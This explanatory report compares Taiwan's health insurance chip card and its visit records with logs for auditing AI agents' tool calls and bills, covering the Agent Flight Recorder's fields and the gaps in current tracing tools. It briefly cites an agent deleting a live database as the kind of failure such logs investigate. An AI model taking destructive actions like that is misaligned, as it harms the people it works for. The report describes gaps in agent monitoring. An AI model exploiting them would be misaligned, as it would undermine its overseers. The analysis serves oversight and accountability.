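# Taiwan's health insurance card as a model for logging and auditing the actions of AI agents

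## Taiwan's health card and the idea of a similar log for AI agents

Taiwan's National Health Insurance card is a chip card that people show when they visit a doctor, dentist or pharmacy. Clinics and hospitals use it to identify the patient and record the visit, and they send the data to the public insurer that pays most of the bill. The insurer can search the data for duplicate services and for bills that look false or inflated.

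Whoever pays for the work of an AI agent has a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. The agent could carry a record of each action, as a Taiwanese patient carries a record of each visit, so that the payer can later find repeated work and inflated bills. This report examines the comparison as an analogy and does not describe an existing scheme. The analogy is appealing because Taiwan has used the card nationwide for more than twenty years, long enough to produce results, but it is weakened by the possibility that some of those results owe little to the card.

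### One insurer and many private providers

Taiwan launched National Health Insurance in March 1995. Until then, about 59 percent of the population had health cover, through separate schemes for groups such as labourers, farmers and government employees. Membership is now compulsory, and a single public insurer, the National Health Insurance Administration, covers almost 24 million people. At the end of 2024, it had contracts with 22,352 hospitals and clinics, or 91 percent of all those in the country.

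The state runs the insurance, but most hospitals are privately owned. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health policy foundation, reports that 83 percent of hospitals and 74 percent of beds were private in 2020. Patients can choose any of these providers, and *Introduction to the National Health Insurance of Taiwan* (Lee, 2022) explains that they can go to a hospital without a referral from a family doctor. Going without one costs a little more. The basic charge to the patient at a top-tier medical centre is NT$420 without a referral and NT$170 with one, compared with NT$50 (under two US dollars) at a neighbourhood clinic. So people in Taiwan see doctors often. The commonly cited figure is about 15 visits per person a year, and the insurer's latest annual report gives 16.4 outpatient visits for 2024.

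Payment mostly follows the service. The insurer's fee schedule listed 4,872 diagnostic and treatment items in December 2024, and a provider claims a number of points for each item it delivers. A point was originally worth one New Taiwan dollar, so spending rose with volume. The government then capped annual spending, starting with dentistry in 1998 and reaching the whole system in 2002. Since then, according to the Ministry of Health and Welfare, the value of a point has depended on the budget allocation and the total of claims. In simplified form:

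value of one point = budget ÷ total points claimed

Suppose the budget is NT$100 million and providers together claim 100 million points. Each point is worth NT$1, so a clinic that claims a million points receives NT$1 million. The next year, the budget stays the same but every other provider claims 10 percent more. A point is now worth about NT$0.91, and the clinic receives about NT$90,000 less if it does the same work. If it had also raised its claims by 10 percent, it would still have received NT$1 million. The Commonwealth Fund considers the cap effective at controlling costs, but adds that it forces institutions to maximise their volume to stay financially stable.

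The same arithmetic applies to dishonest claims. If our clinic alone adds 100,000 points for services it never delivered, it gains almost NT$99,000, and that money comes out of the other providers' payments. The insurer's total spending does not move. (The real system is messier: hospitals share six regional budgets, and the insurer guarantees the price of a point for some items.)

### Why this invites duplication and overbilling

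Patients can receive duplicate care without anyone being dishonest. A patient with a persistent cough sees one doctor on Monday, is unhappy with the answer and sees another on Thursday. Each doctor orders a chest X-ray, and each clinic bills the insurer for it. The second doctor may not know about the first X-ray and has no financial reason to look for it. The patient has little reason to object, because the basic charge for a visit stays the same however many tests the clinic orders.

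Cheng and Tsai (2025), in *The effect of a medication safety reminder letter for high-risk patients*, link "doctor-shopping" to free choice of provider under mainly per-service payment, and they describe duplicate medication as more common in Taiwan than in other countries. That comparison comes from the background to their study, which tested whether a letter from the insurer prompts patients to ask about their prescriptions. The insurer's data on CT scans, which Taipei Medical University reports for 2017, provide more direct evidence. In 127,000 outpatient cases, the patient did not return to the original hospital within 30 days of the scan. In another 42,000, the patient sought care at a different hospital without going back for the report. The two groups of scans cost 740 million points. Some patients had the same examination again at the second hospital, but the 42,000 counts people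 who went elsewhere, so it overstates the number of repeat scans.

Overbilling has a different cause. The provider performs the service, decides what to call it and writes the claim. The insurer knows exactly what the provider claimed but didn't see the service performed. The patient was there but seldom knows which items the provider later claimed, or whether they were necessary.

The insurer also cannot check every claim afterwards. Providers file about 390 million outpatient claims a year, or roughly 130,000 for each of the insurer's 2,980 employees. Computer programs reject claims that break explicit rules, such as an age limit on a treatment. Beyond that, the insurer relies heavily on samples. Medical experts read the patient records behind some of the claims. When those claims are a random sample, the insurer applies the rejection rate to the whole set, so if the experts reject 3 percent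 of the sample, it cuts payment for the whole set by 3 percent. This limits what a provider can gain on average from bad claims, but it doesn't show the insurer which unsampled claims were bad.

### The encyclopedia description of the card

A common encyclopedia description presents the card as an answer to these problems. According to this description, the chip has 32 kilobytes of memory that includes "provider and patient profiles" and is used to identify and reduce insurance fraud, overcharges, and duplicate services and tests. The claim needs checking because it does not distinguish between what the chip stores, what its designers hoped for, and whether fraud and duplication really fell.

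The date of the encyclopedia's source is a reason for caution. The source is a September 2003 paper by Yuh-Ning Chen, who also helped an industry association with a profile of the project, the Smart Card Alliance's *The Taiwan Health Care Smart Card Project* (2005). The profile lists identity fraud and false claims by health care institutions among the problems with the older paper card, so fighting fraud was a real aim of the project. But it also records that in September 2003 paper cards were still in use alongside the new ones, 70 percent of hospitals and clinics were online, and the chip stored only a name, a date of birth and a national ID number. A paper written that month could describe a plan to reduce fraud but could hardly report that fraud had fallen.

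The insurer itself makes more modest claims for the card. The National Health Insurance Administration's *Security mechanisms of the NHI card* says the card's main function is to identify the insured person and help doctors reach a correct diagnosis, and notes that the chip is too small for complete medical records. Lee, who wrote from inside the insurer, says the card can help to detect fraud, but through analysis of the data that providers upload each day. That analysis takes place in the insurer's database, after the patient has used the card. Lee likewise credits a fall in overlapping prescriptions to MediCloud, the insurer's central system for doctors to look up a patient's records from other providers.

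There is a case for giving each AI agent its own portable record if Taiwan's results came from the card itself. But if they came from the database, these records would achieve little until somebody collected them from many agents and compared them.

### Agents, tool calls and tokens

A chatbot answers questions with text, while an agent can also take actions such as searching a database, editing a file or booking a flight. Each request the agent makes to a program or service is a tool call, and one task may take hundreds of them. In the companion report to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) treat this ability to act and directly affect other systems as the main difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

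Sellers of AI models bill most use by the token, a unit of text that may be a whole word or part of one. The customer generally pays for the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes. An outside service that the agent calls may charge separately, per search or per purchase.

Suppose a company has an agent compare suppliers. The agent reads a price list of 20,000 tokens and reads it again an hour later. At an invented but plausible price of $5 per million tokens, the second reading costs ten cents, or $1,000 a month if the company runs ten thousand such tasks. The company sees only the finished comparison and an invoice with a total, so it cannot tell that the agent read the list twice, or whether the second reading was waste, since the supplier might have changed its prices in between. The invoice would look much the same if the agent's seller had overstated the number of tokens.

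So this payer, like Taiwan's insurer, receives a bill for work it did not watch. It is worse off in one respect, because a patient is there when a doctor provides treatment, while an agent can work through the night with no human present at any step. Taiwan's cap spreads the cost of a false claim over the other providers, whereas a customer who pays by the token bears the whole cost of each needless token.

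The obvious remedy is a log, a file to which software adds an entry for each event, normally with the time. Bengio and colleagues already include auditability among their ten principles for managing the risks of agents, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. They cite a proposal from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for an "action ledger" that users could inspect afterwards. This would be faster than making the agent wait for the user to approve each step. Much of this thinking concerns accountability and the investigation of incidents. A log could also be used to check an invoice, but it would need to record quantities and prices as well as actions.

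The card analogy is weaker if the company that runs an agent also keeps the agent's log. In Taiwan the clinic writes the entry, the patient holds the card and the insurer pays. The patient earns nothing from a visit and so has no stake in a longer list of services. The company may well earn more with every token the agent uses, so a company that keeps the log is closer to a clinic that keeps its patients' cards.

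### Hashes and digital signatures

Two standard techniques make it harder to doctor such a log. One is hashing, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With the hash function SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If a customer keeps the fingerprint of a log entry that reads "1 search, $0.40" and somebody later changes the entry to "$4.00", the customer can compute the fingerprint again and see that it no longer matches. This works only if the customer keeps the original fingerprint out of the other party's reach, because anyone who can replace both the entry and its fingerprint can hide the change.

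A digital signature is computed from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for an altered message. Some agents already sign what they send. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, as Bengio and colleagues describe, signs its outgoing web requests so that the receiving site can tell them from an impostor's. Signatures on the receipts that services send back would be more useful to a payer. If a search service signs a receipt for "1 search, $0.40" and the agent's operator changes the price to $4.00, the signature no longer matches the receipt. However, a valid signature doesn't prove that the search took place, because the service can sign a receipt for a search it never ran.

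## What the card records at each visit, and what the insurer receives

Every visit record in Taiwan's system carries a signature with a similar limit. The card reader computes it from the patient's ID number, the clinic's code and the time of the visit, according to the National Health Insurance Administration's field-by-field specification of the card, *健保卡存放內容* (2024). The signature links the patient to the clinic at that time, but it does not cover the diagnosis, treatment or price, which clinic staff enter.

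### One visit, step by step

A clinic's card reader contains its own chip card, a security module issued by the insurer. Before the reader can be used, the insurer's data centre has to confirm over a private network that the module is genuine. The insurer, then called the Bureau of National Health Insurance, reported about 50,000 of these checks a day in its 2010 slides, *The Information Management System & Healthcare Smart Card Project*.

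The receptionist then inserts the woman's card, and the clinic's software asks the insurer whether her cover is in force. The card used to handle part of this check by holding an allowance of six visits, and patients who had used them up had to update it at a reader. Similarly, people had to replace the older paper card after six stamps (Taipei Times, 2022). The insurer cut the allowance to three visits for citizens in 2019, and in January 2023 the Ministry of Health and Welfare removed the six-visit rule from its regulation. The ministry's *全民健康保險保險憑證製發及存取資料管理辦法部分條文修正條文* (2023) attributes the change to improved networks and to new card software from 2021 that could check a patient's status live.

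In the consulting room, the doctor inserts a professional card, which together with the patient's card gives access to the medical entries. Under the Ministry of Health and Welfare's regulation on the card's issue and use (*全民健康保險保險憑證製發及存取資料管理辦法*), the doctor must read the earlier entries as far as the patient's care requires. If another hospital gave the patient a chest CT scan last week, the doctor can notice it at this point.

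After the consultation, the clinic records the visit on her card. The reader supplies the date and time, the clinic's code (from the security module), the doctor's ID number (from the professional card) and a visit sequence number. The staff enter the type of visit, the diagnosis, the cost and a code for each drug or test. So the insurer has fairly strong evidence that the woman's card was in this clinic's reader at 10:14 on Monday, but it has only the clinic's own report of what the doctor did.

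The clinic then has 24 hours to upload the record, and must send one for each use of the card. In 2010 the insurer received about 1.2 million visit records a day, along with 5 million records of prescriptions and scans. Claims for payment arrive separately, and the Bureau of National Health Insurance lists a system for matching them with the uploads. The insurer has reason to question a claim with no matching upload, although a broken card reader could explain it. A match is less informative, since the same clinic produced both the claim and the upload.

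Clinics can also correct their entries. To cancel a visit within 24 hours, the clinic writes another entry with a cancellation code and the minute and second of the original. Other codes delete single drugs or tests. According to the National Health Insurance Administration's upload rules, *健保卡資料上傳格式 2.0 作業說明* (2023), the clinic can no longer change the card after 24 hours, but it can still delete the uploaded record and send a new one. It might do this when a patient later proves that an injury happened at work. The card and the database can then legitimately hold different versions of the same visit.

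### The visit sequence number

The sequence number has seven digits. The first three give the year in Taiwan's calendar, and the last four are a running number. In 2026, which is year 115, an entry might have the number 1150007. At the next ordinary visit, the card reader adds one to the running number, which becomes 0008.

The number advances when a patient consults a doctor, dentist or practitioner of Chinese medicine, makes an emergency visit, or has a planned admission. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Regulations Governing the National Health Insurance Medical Care* exclude discharge from hospital, scheduled tests, collecting medicines from a pharmacy, and every treatment after the first in the same course. The regulations define a course separately for each type of treatment. A course is up to six sessions within 30 days for physical rehabilitation, any number of sessions within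 30 days for haemodialysis, and two days for dressing changes on a simple wound.

The insurer's upload rules include the case of a patient who falls and receives an order for six physiotherapy sessions at an orthopaedic clinic. The first session is on the day of the consultation, and that visit gets a sequence number. The clinic must also record the other five sessions, but it leaves their sequence numbers blank. A separate counter on the card goes up by one each time a provider uses the card for a visit of any type. After six sessions on six days, the sequence number has risen by one and the counter by six.

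The running number is useful to an auditor because it continues from one clinic to the next. If the insurer holds numbers 7 and 9 from the woman's card but not 8, some clinic has either cancelled a visit or failed to upload it. Contacts with a blank number, which include most of a dialysis patient's treatment, leave no such gap when they are missing.

Since introducing version 2.0 of the upload format in 2023, the insurer has told records apart mainly by a 20-character visit identifier instead of the sequence number. The clinic's software obtains this identifier even for contacts whose sequence number is blank. The record of a later contact also includes the identifier of the visit that led to it. When the woman collects her medicine, the pharmacy's record includes the identifier of the doctor's consultation, so the insurer can tell a second dispensing of one prescription from a second prescription.

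When a failure prevents a visit from getting a normal number, the clinic uploads an exception code, such as C000 for a power cut or A010 for a faulty reader. The code for a damaged chip is B000, for which the National Health Insurance Administration's *異常就醫序號* (2023) prescribes regular comparisons with the card-issuing system and spot checks with patients. Without such checks, clinics could easily bypass the card by uploading exception codes.

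A patient who forgets her card pays the full price. If she brings the card within ten working days, she gets back all but her own share, and the clinic uploads the visit with both the time it took place and the time she presented the card. If she never comes back, the visit does not count as insured and the clinic uploads nothing.

### What fits on the chip

The chip has four sections, each with a fixed amount of room.

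| Section | Contents | Room for |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data | Card number, name, ID number, date of birth, sex, date of issue | One set |
| Insurance data | Serious-illness status, latest sequence number, visits, running totals of visits and costs | 6 visits, 6 preventive services, 11 prenatal checks |
| Medical data | Prescriptions, treatments, tests, drug allergies | 60 prescription or test items, 30 long-term prescription items, 10 major tests or operations, 3 allergies |
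| Public health data | Vaccinations, wishes on organ donation and end-of-life care | 40 vaccinations |

The card keeps the latest six visits, and each new visit replaces the oldest. At the average of 16.4 outpatient visits a year, six visits cover a little over four months. An auditor would most like to examine the visits of a patient who sees a doctor 100 times a year, but for that patient the card covers only about three weeks.

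The 60 items go back further for most people. Each item is a row of codes for a drug, treatment or test, with the dose frequency, number of days and total quantity where they apply. One item takes 61 characters under the specification's field lengths, so all 60 need fewer than 4,000. The clinic's software uses the insurer's fee schedule and drug list to turn the codes back into names. Expensive procedures such as CT and MRI scans also go into ten places of their own, so that a run of ordinary prescriptions doesn't push them off the card. One reason for recording them, according to the specification, is to avoid repeat procedures.

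The Smart Card Alliance lists the chip's memory as 32 kilobytes, with 22 for the four sections and 10 in reserve. A more recent National Health Insurance Administration page lists it as 36K. The insurer may have moved to a slightly larger chip, or the two figures may count different parts of the same memory; neither source explains the difference. Either size could hold about a dozen pages of plain text but not an X-ray image.

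The contractor's 25-month term began on 12 April 2001. The Smart Card Alliance also says the insurer issued 22 million cards that month, but this must be a mistake, because its own timetable has the cards being manufactured in the contract's second year. Patients used both paper and chip cards from July 2003, and the chip card came into full use in January 2004.

The card also can't be treated as a full list of a patient's visits. For good reasons, the rules let a patient who seeks care for a mental illness, HIV infection or an injury from sexual assault ask the provider to leave the visit off the card.

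### Who can read the card and who can write to it

Someone who finds a lost card can't read its data with an ordinary card reader, because the chip responds only to readers that have one of the insurer's security modules. The insurer can also cancel the lost card so that nobody can use it to obtain care.

Within a clinic, the professional card keeps diagnoses and prescriptions from staff who have no medical reason to see them. It also links each entry to a particular professional, because the card reader copies the professional's ID number into the upload. A doctor whose card is damaged or at home may use an approved backup card, but the ID number on the backup is the institution's code, so the entry identifies the clinic and not the doctor.

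Patients can set a PIN on the card. A doctor with a professional card and the right equipment then sees only the basic data until the patient enters the PIN. This lets a patient keep an old diagnosis private from a new dentist, but it also lets her hide a recent prescription from the doctor treating her. If she refuses to give the PIN, the clinic can still treat her under an exception code, and the insurer checks uses of that code against its list of people who have set a PIN.

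The printing on the card guards against forgery and swapped photographs. It includes fine interlaced line patterns, tiny lettering, ultraviolet print and ink that changes colour with the viewing angle. In 2010 the photograph was optional, and about 90 percent of cards had one. Without a photograph, the receptionist has much less to compare with the person at the desk, so the clinic has to ask for another identity document.

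These protections control who can access the card, but they do not check what an authorised provider writes to it. Thousands of hospitals, clinics and pharmacies are authorised because the system depends on their entries. The specification has no field for the patient to confirm a visit. Patients also cannot read the chip at home, although the insurer must provide readers at its own offices and at local government offices. The insurer's phone app shows patients what providers have uploaded and claimed, but it uses data from the central database rather than the chip.

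### How doctors used the card at one hospital

Providers must read and write the card, which takes time. In *Detection of Potential Drug-Drug Interactions for Outpatients across Hospitals*, Yeh, Hsu and colleagues (2014) measured how much time it took at Wan Fang Hospital, a 750-bed teaching hospital in Taipei. They connected the hospital's prescribing software to the card so that it would warn doctors when a new drug might interact with one the patient was already taking. They then logged every card operation in the endocrinology department from August to October 2007. They chose this department because its patients often have chronic diseases and go to several hospitals.

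Doctors read the card in 8,246 of 11,612 visits, or 71 percent. Reading took about 20 seconds. Writing each prescription to the card took 1 minute 53 seconds on average, so the 10,036 prescriptions that the department issued in those three months would take about 315 hours. The hospital moved this work from doctors to cashiers, which saved the doctors time, but the person who made the entry had not seen the treatment.

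In a third of the reads, doctors found at least one medicine that the patient was still taking. They found 21,684 such medicines in all, 83 percent of them from the patient's most recent visit. Yeh and colleagues conclude that 60 places are enough for this kind of check. The 83 percent figure gives that some support, because it suggests that doctors seldom need to look far back. But the study counted only medicines that were on the cards, so it could not include any that an earlier clinic had failed to record, that newer items had replaced, or that the patient had bought without insurance.

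The benefit was small. Over the three months, the software raised only seven warnings, and doctors changed two prescriptions. The hospital had limited its list of interactions to 360 pairs of drugs to avoid giving doctors too many alerts. The study also tested only for interactions, not for repeated prescriptions, so it can't show how much duplication the card prevented. The more relevant result here is that doctors read the card in only 71 percent of visits, even though the software made reading easy and the researchers were keeping a log.

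### Why the insurer built a central database

On an older page, the insurer, then called the Bureau of National Health Insurance, acknowledged that the 60-place limit leaves out much of a patient's prescription history and announced a plan for a complete database built from claims and card uploads. It opened the database as PharmaCloud in 2013 and later extended it into MediCloud, which also covers test reports and images.

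When the woman with the cough gives a blood sample, the laboratory may need two days, and by then she and her card are at home. A larger chip would not solve this. The ministry cited this delay and the chip's limited capacity as its reasons for changing the regulation in 2023. The insurer can now tell providers to send some data straight to its database without writing them to the card. The ministry also added test results, scans and discharge summaries to the data allowed on the card, but in practice a scan has to go to the database.

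The card is now used mainly to open central records. According to the National Health Insurance Administration's leaflet on MediCloud, *健保醫療資訊雲端查詢系統*, a doctor can open these records once the system has checked three cards: the clinic's security module, the professional's card and the patient's card. The insurer credits the system with large savings on repeated tests and medicines. MediCloud is in daily use, but in April 2026 the insurer was answering complaints and suggestions from the national doctors' association about how version 2.0 works.

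The chip is also of limited use as a backup when the central system is down. A network fault can make the card reader unusable, and the insurer has an exception code for visits when this happens. The doctor then cannot read the six visits recorded on the patient's card.

This history is a reason to give AI agents a credential that opens a shared log, rather than a log they carry with them. Storage limits matter little here because agents have plenty of storage. Timing still matters, because a refund or a corrected price may reach the payer after the agent has stopped running.

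### The virtual card

Taiwan now also has a virtual card, a QR code in the insurer's phone app, which the 2023 amendment added to the regulation. According to the official explanation, this card has no chip to write to, so the record of the visit goes to the insurer's database. These visits leave no portable record, but the patient still identifies herself, the clinic still obtains a sequence number, and the doctor can still open MediCloud.

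The virtual card app changes the code every five minutes so that nobody can photograph it and use it later, according to the National Health Insurance Administration's *虛擬健保卡問答集第七版* (2023). A security module in the cloud replaces the one in the reader, according to the agency's technical briefing for providers, *112年虛擬健保卡維護案系統技術說明會* (2023). The doctor still needs a physical professional card. After the clinic scans the code, its software keeps the patient's data available for up to an hour, or until the clinic scans the next patient's code.

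A patient can also lend the virtual card, such as to a relative who collects her medicine. The National Health Insurance Administration's *虛擬健保卡授權流程* limits the loan to one month for people outside the household and calls for an email notice when the borrower uses the card. The insurer has no comparable way to know when someone else is holding a plastic card.

The virtual card still supplements the plastic one. The insurer issues it free to people who already have a physical card, for use in the kinds of visit it approves. In 2022 the insurer extended it to telemedicine, home care and video consultations, and applications rose during the pandemic as patients became more willing to see a doctor remotely. The National Health Insurance Administration advises patients to ask in advance whether the virtual card is accepted, because one department of a hospital may take it and another may not.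 Under the upload rules as revised in July 2024, parents still had to bring the plastic card for a newborn who had no insurance of its own.

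## What a record of one agent action would contain

Taiwan had an obvious unit to record because a clinic visit has a clear beginning and end. An agent's work is harder to divide. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), the field has not settled on a unit, because a single call to the model is too small and a record of everything the agent did on a task is expensive. The choice matters to a payer because some charges are visible at one level of detail but not at another.

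### Task, model call or tool call

In an invented example, a manufacturer asks an agent to check 40 suppliers. For each one, the agent buys a $2 company report from an online seller, reads it and writes a short assessment. The manufacturer expects to pay $80 for the reports, but the seller bills it $84.

The coarsest option is one record for the whole task. A code example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does this, with a single entry that lists the task, the model, the final status and the total tool calls, tokens and cost. Such a record would show the manufacturer that the task cost more than expected, but not whether the agent had bought two reports twice or ordered two extra ones on subsidiaries.

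At the other extreme, a log would record each model call, meaning one request to the model and its reply. Sellers count tokens at this level, so checking a token bill in detail requires these records. But the model only proposes an action, such as placing an order. The software around it may then block the order, change it or send it twice, and a record of the model call alone would not show this.

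The tool call lies in between. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues argue that it should be the basic unit of analysis. They are concerned with permission, and an agent uses somebody else's authority when it calls a tool. The unit also suits a payer, because an outside service usually charges for each call. A log of tool calls would contain each order with the name of the company, so the manufacturer could look for the two extra orders.

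A log of tool calls also has gaps. It leaves out the tokens the model uses between orders, and one call can contain many actions. For example, if the agent writes a script that orders ten reports, running the script is a single tool call. The AI company Anthropic partly addresses the second gap in its coding agent, Claude Code. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes an identifier to the commands it runs, and programs started by those commands can attach their own records to it. This helps only if the programs use the identifier.

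An auditor can use records at more than one level. Claude Code, for example, starts a record for each user request and places the model calls and tool calls under it. The most useful basic entry for the manufacturer would be the tool call, with a reference to the task and to the model call that led to it. The closest equivalent of a clinic visit is a single transaction with an outside service, which may take several tool calls, such as a search, an order and a download. A shared identifier could link these calls, as Taiwan's visit identifier links a pharmacy's record to the doctor's consultation.

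### The eight fields of the Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a much fuller record. Its prototype intercepts an agent's tool calls and logs each one as a structured event with eight fields. The prototype is designed for disputes after serious failures, such as an agent deleting a company's live database, and much of the paper is about making the log hard to alter without detection.

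*Intent* is the action the model proposed, including the tool's name and arguments. *Execution* is what the software ran. These usually match, but a difference helps locate a fault. If the model proposed a standard report at $2 and the software ordered a premium one at $6, the error arose between the model and the seller.

*Policy evaluation* lists the automatic rules applied to the action, their version and the result (allow, deny or refer to a person). *Human approval* gives the name of the person who authorised the action, the time and the prompt they saw. This record would make it hard for the manufacturer to dispute a purchase that its buyer had approved after seeing the price.

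*Effects* covers what the action returned or changed, including any error message. Bindschaedler and colleagues want it to record the observable outcome, without the agent's interpretation. For a purchase, this would be the seller's response.

*Context* lists the material the agent had consulted, with a fingerprint of each source, and records whether the agent was working in a test or live environment. If the agent read a supplier's price list twice, matching fingerprints would show that the list had not changed in between. *Code* identifies the versions of the agent and its tools. *Delegation* applies when one agent works for another. It records which agent made the request, the limits of the authority it passed on and the matching event in that agent's log.

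Separate fields make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the entry in which a rule had checked a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct one. The researchers wrote both the scenario and the queries, so real investigations may show a smaller difference. But the text search failed because the words it looked for also appeared in unrelated entries, which is a common problem.

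### The case for leaving out the model's reasoning

None of the eight fields holds reasoning text, which a model writes as it works through a problem before acting. Bindschaedler and colleagues left it out because it varies between providers and between versions of a model, which makes it a poor basis for comparison. It can also expose private information or intellectual property, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

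By contrast, the auditability principle in the Singapore Consensus calls for developers to log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected, along with inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. This reasoning may be hard to obtain. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) compared the records of six widely used agent systems and found that the gap in reasoning was the only one that did not depend on the system. The study was a small pilot in which one person classified a single worked example from each system.

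Leaving out the reasoning makes a bill harder to check. A second purchase of the same report may be a mistake or a deliberate update, and the other fields may not show which. On Taiwan's card, the diagnosis code gives at least a rough reason for the visit. A one-line statement of purpose could do the same for an agent's action. The sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes such a line, which records that the agent read a file to check a test configuration. The agent would be writing its own justification, much as the clinic chooses its own diagnosis code.

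### Fields that a billing audit needs

The recorder's eight fields and timestamp cover most of what an auditor needs to look for repeated work. They are less useful for checking prices, because the schema has no field for the agreed price or the amount charged. If the seller's response includes a charge, it would appear under effects, but the schema doesn't require the response to include one.

A shared request identifier is also missing. The recorder numbers each event, but the seller doesn't know that number and so can't print it on an invoice. If the seller's bill has 42 lines at $2 each, the manufacturer can match the totals but may struggle to match each line to its order.

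*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple proposition that more entries cannot make up for a missing field. An auditor who applies a rule to a log can conclude that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough to decide. If the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the result is always the third. For example, if the rule is that the agent must never pay more than the agreed price, and the log records a million purchases but no agreed prices, the auditor cannot decide whether any of those purchases complied.

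The table compares the recorder with Taiwan's visit record, including the parts that the clinic uploads.

| What the auditor looks for | Taiwan's visit record | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Clinic's code, professional's ID number | Recorder's identity, versions of agent and tools |
| For whom | Patient's ID number | Requesting agent; human approver, if any |
| When, and in what order | Time, visit sequence number | Time, event sequence number |
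| Reason | Diagnosis code | No field |
| Service | Code for each drug or test, with quantity | Exact request that the software ran |
| Result | Mostly in the central database | Effects |
| Agreed price | In the insurer's fee schedule | No field |
| Amount charged | Cost of the visit | No field |
| Identifier both sides know | Visit identifier | No field |

Taiwan's visit record can rely on the fee schedule for prices. But agents buy from sellers who set their own prices, so the record of each purchase needs either the price or a reference to a dated price list.

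The fee schedule also gives a CT scan the same code at every hospital, whereas two sellers may describe the same company report in different ways. Even tool names vary between agent systems, so software has to strip prefixes from them before it can convert logs to the common format in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026).

With the missing fields added, a complete record of one purchase in the invented example could look like this:

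| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Task 0412, action 17; 30 November 2026, 10:14:07 UTC |
| Intent | Buy the standard report on Harbour Metals |
| Policy evaluation | Allowed by purchasing rules, version 3 (limit of $5 per item) |
| Human approval | Not required below $5 |
| Execution | One order to the report seller for company 20471, standard report |
| Effects | Seller returned a 14-page report, fingerprint 9c41e07b… |
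| Context | Supplier list of 27 November, fingerprint 51fa2d90…; live environment |
| Code | Agent version 2.3, purchasing tool version 1.8 |
| Delegation | Request from the planning agent, action 3; spending limit $100 |
| Purpose (added) | First check of this supplier |
| Agreed price (added) | $2.00 per report, seller's price list of 1 November |
| Amount charged (added) | $2.00 |
| Seller's request identifier (added) | R-88213 |
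| Model call (added) | M-52: 6,200 tokens read, 140 written |

The amount charged may change. If the seller refunds the $2 a week later, the refund should go in a new entry that refers to action 17, and nobody should edit the original entry. Taiwanese clinics cancel a visit in the same way.

### What monitoring tools record today

Many companies that run agents already keep logs, mainly to find faults and delays. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 approaches to logging. Most kept inputs, results, timing and some context, while fewer kept reasoning or permissions. The survey groups cost with timestamps and token counts, so an approach counted in that category may not record cost.

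Monitoring tools increasingly share a vocabulary. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which were still in development in April 2026, define fields for the model, the agent, the provider's response identifier and the numbers of tokens read and written. Operators have to opt in to record the text of messages. The list for an agent call has no field for a price or a human approval. It has a separate field for the number of input tokens served from the provider's cache, which a payer needs if the provider charges less for them.

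Claude Code's traces can also include the token counts and Anthropic's request identifier for each model call, and, for each tool call, the time the agent spent waiting for permission. *Claude Code*, a guide from the monitoring company Last9, also lists a dollar cost for each model request. A customer could check much of a token bill against these records, although the token counts come from the company that sells the tokens.

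The records are less complete for purchases from anyone else. Tracing is off by default, and when an administrator turns it on, the traces still omit prompts, detailed tool inputs and tool outputs unless further settings are enabled for each. Without those settings, our manufacturer would see that the agent had called the purchasing tool 42 times but not which companies it had asked about. Nian and colleagues distinguish between a log that covers an action and one that lets an auditor reconstruct it, and this log would only cover the action.

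Even with tool content switched on, Claude Code writes no output entry when a tool call fails or when the agent rereads an unchanged file, according to Anthropic's documentation. The second omission makes sense for debugging because there is nothing new to store, but an auditor looking for repeated reads would have to find them from the entries for the calls themselves.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) has a similar name but proposes a log of a model's whole life, from its training data to its deployment and monitoring. A typical entry records the start of a training run or the completion of a deployment. Separate entries record human decisions, with the name of the person responsible and the reason. The log also covers individual requests to a deployed model, with fingerprints in place of sensitive text, but Nian and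 colleagues point out that it leaves out tool calls, retries and delegation between agents.

The two kinds of log could be read together. If the supplier-checking agent began to buy extra reports on the day its operator deployed a new model, the deployment entry would give the manufacturer a possible cause to investigate. It would not prove that the new model was at fault. Ojewale and colleagues caution that a log shows the order of events, not whether one caused another.

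### How much a card-sized log could hold

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes for a complete log entry, using simulated workloads of 10,000 events. Taiwan's card has 36 kilobytes of memory by the insurer's more recent figure, or 36,864 bytes:

36,864 ÷ 512 = 72 events

If the added billing fields took another 100 bytes per entry, the number would fall to 60. By comparison, one prescription or test takes 61 characters on the card.

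An agent would quickly fill a memory that holds 72 events. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a typical run has between tens and a few hundred recorded steps, and one example has 64. If the supplier-checking agent made three tool calls for each report, the memory would be full after 24 reports. If new entries then replaced the oldest, as they do on the card, the log would contain only the last 24 purchases when the task ended.

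The 72 entries would not include the reports themselves either. The Agent Flight Recorder stores the full content of each event separately and keeps a fingerprint of it in the log. By default, Claude Code allows up to 60 kilobytes for a single piece of logged content, which is more than the card's entire memory.

On an ordinary computer, 100,000 events of 512 bytes take up about 51 megabytes, and the recorder takes around 48 millionths of a second to write each one. The storage limit matters only if the agent presents each service with a credential that holds as little data as a chip card. Such a credential could hold a short summary and a pointer to the full log.

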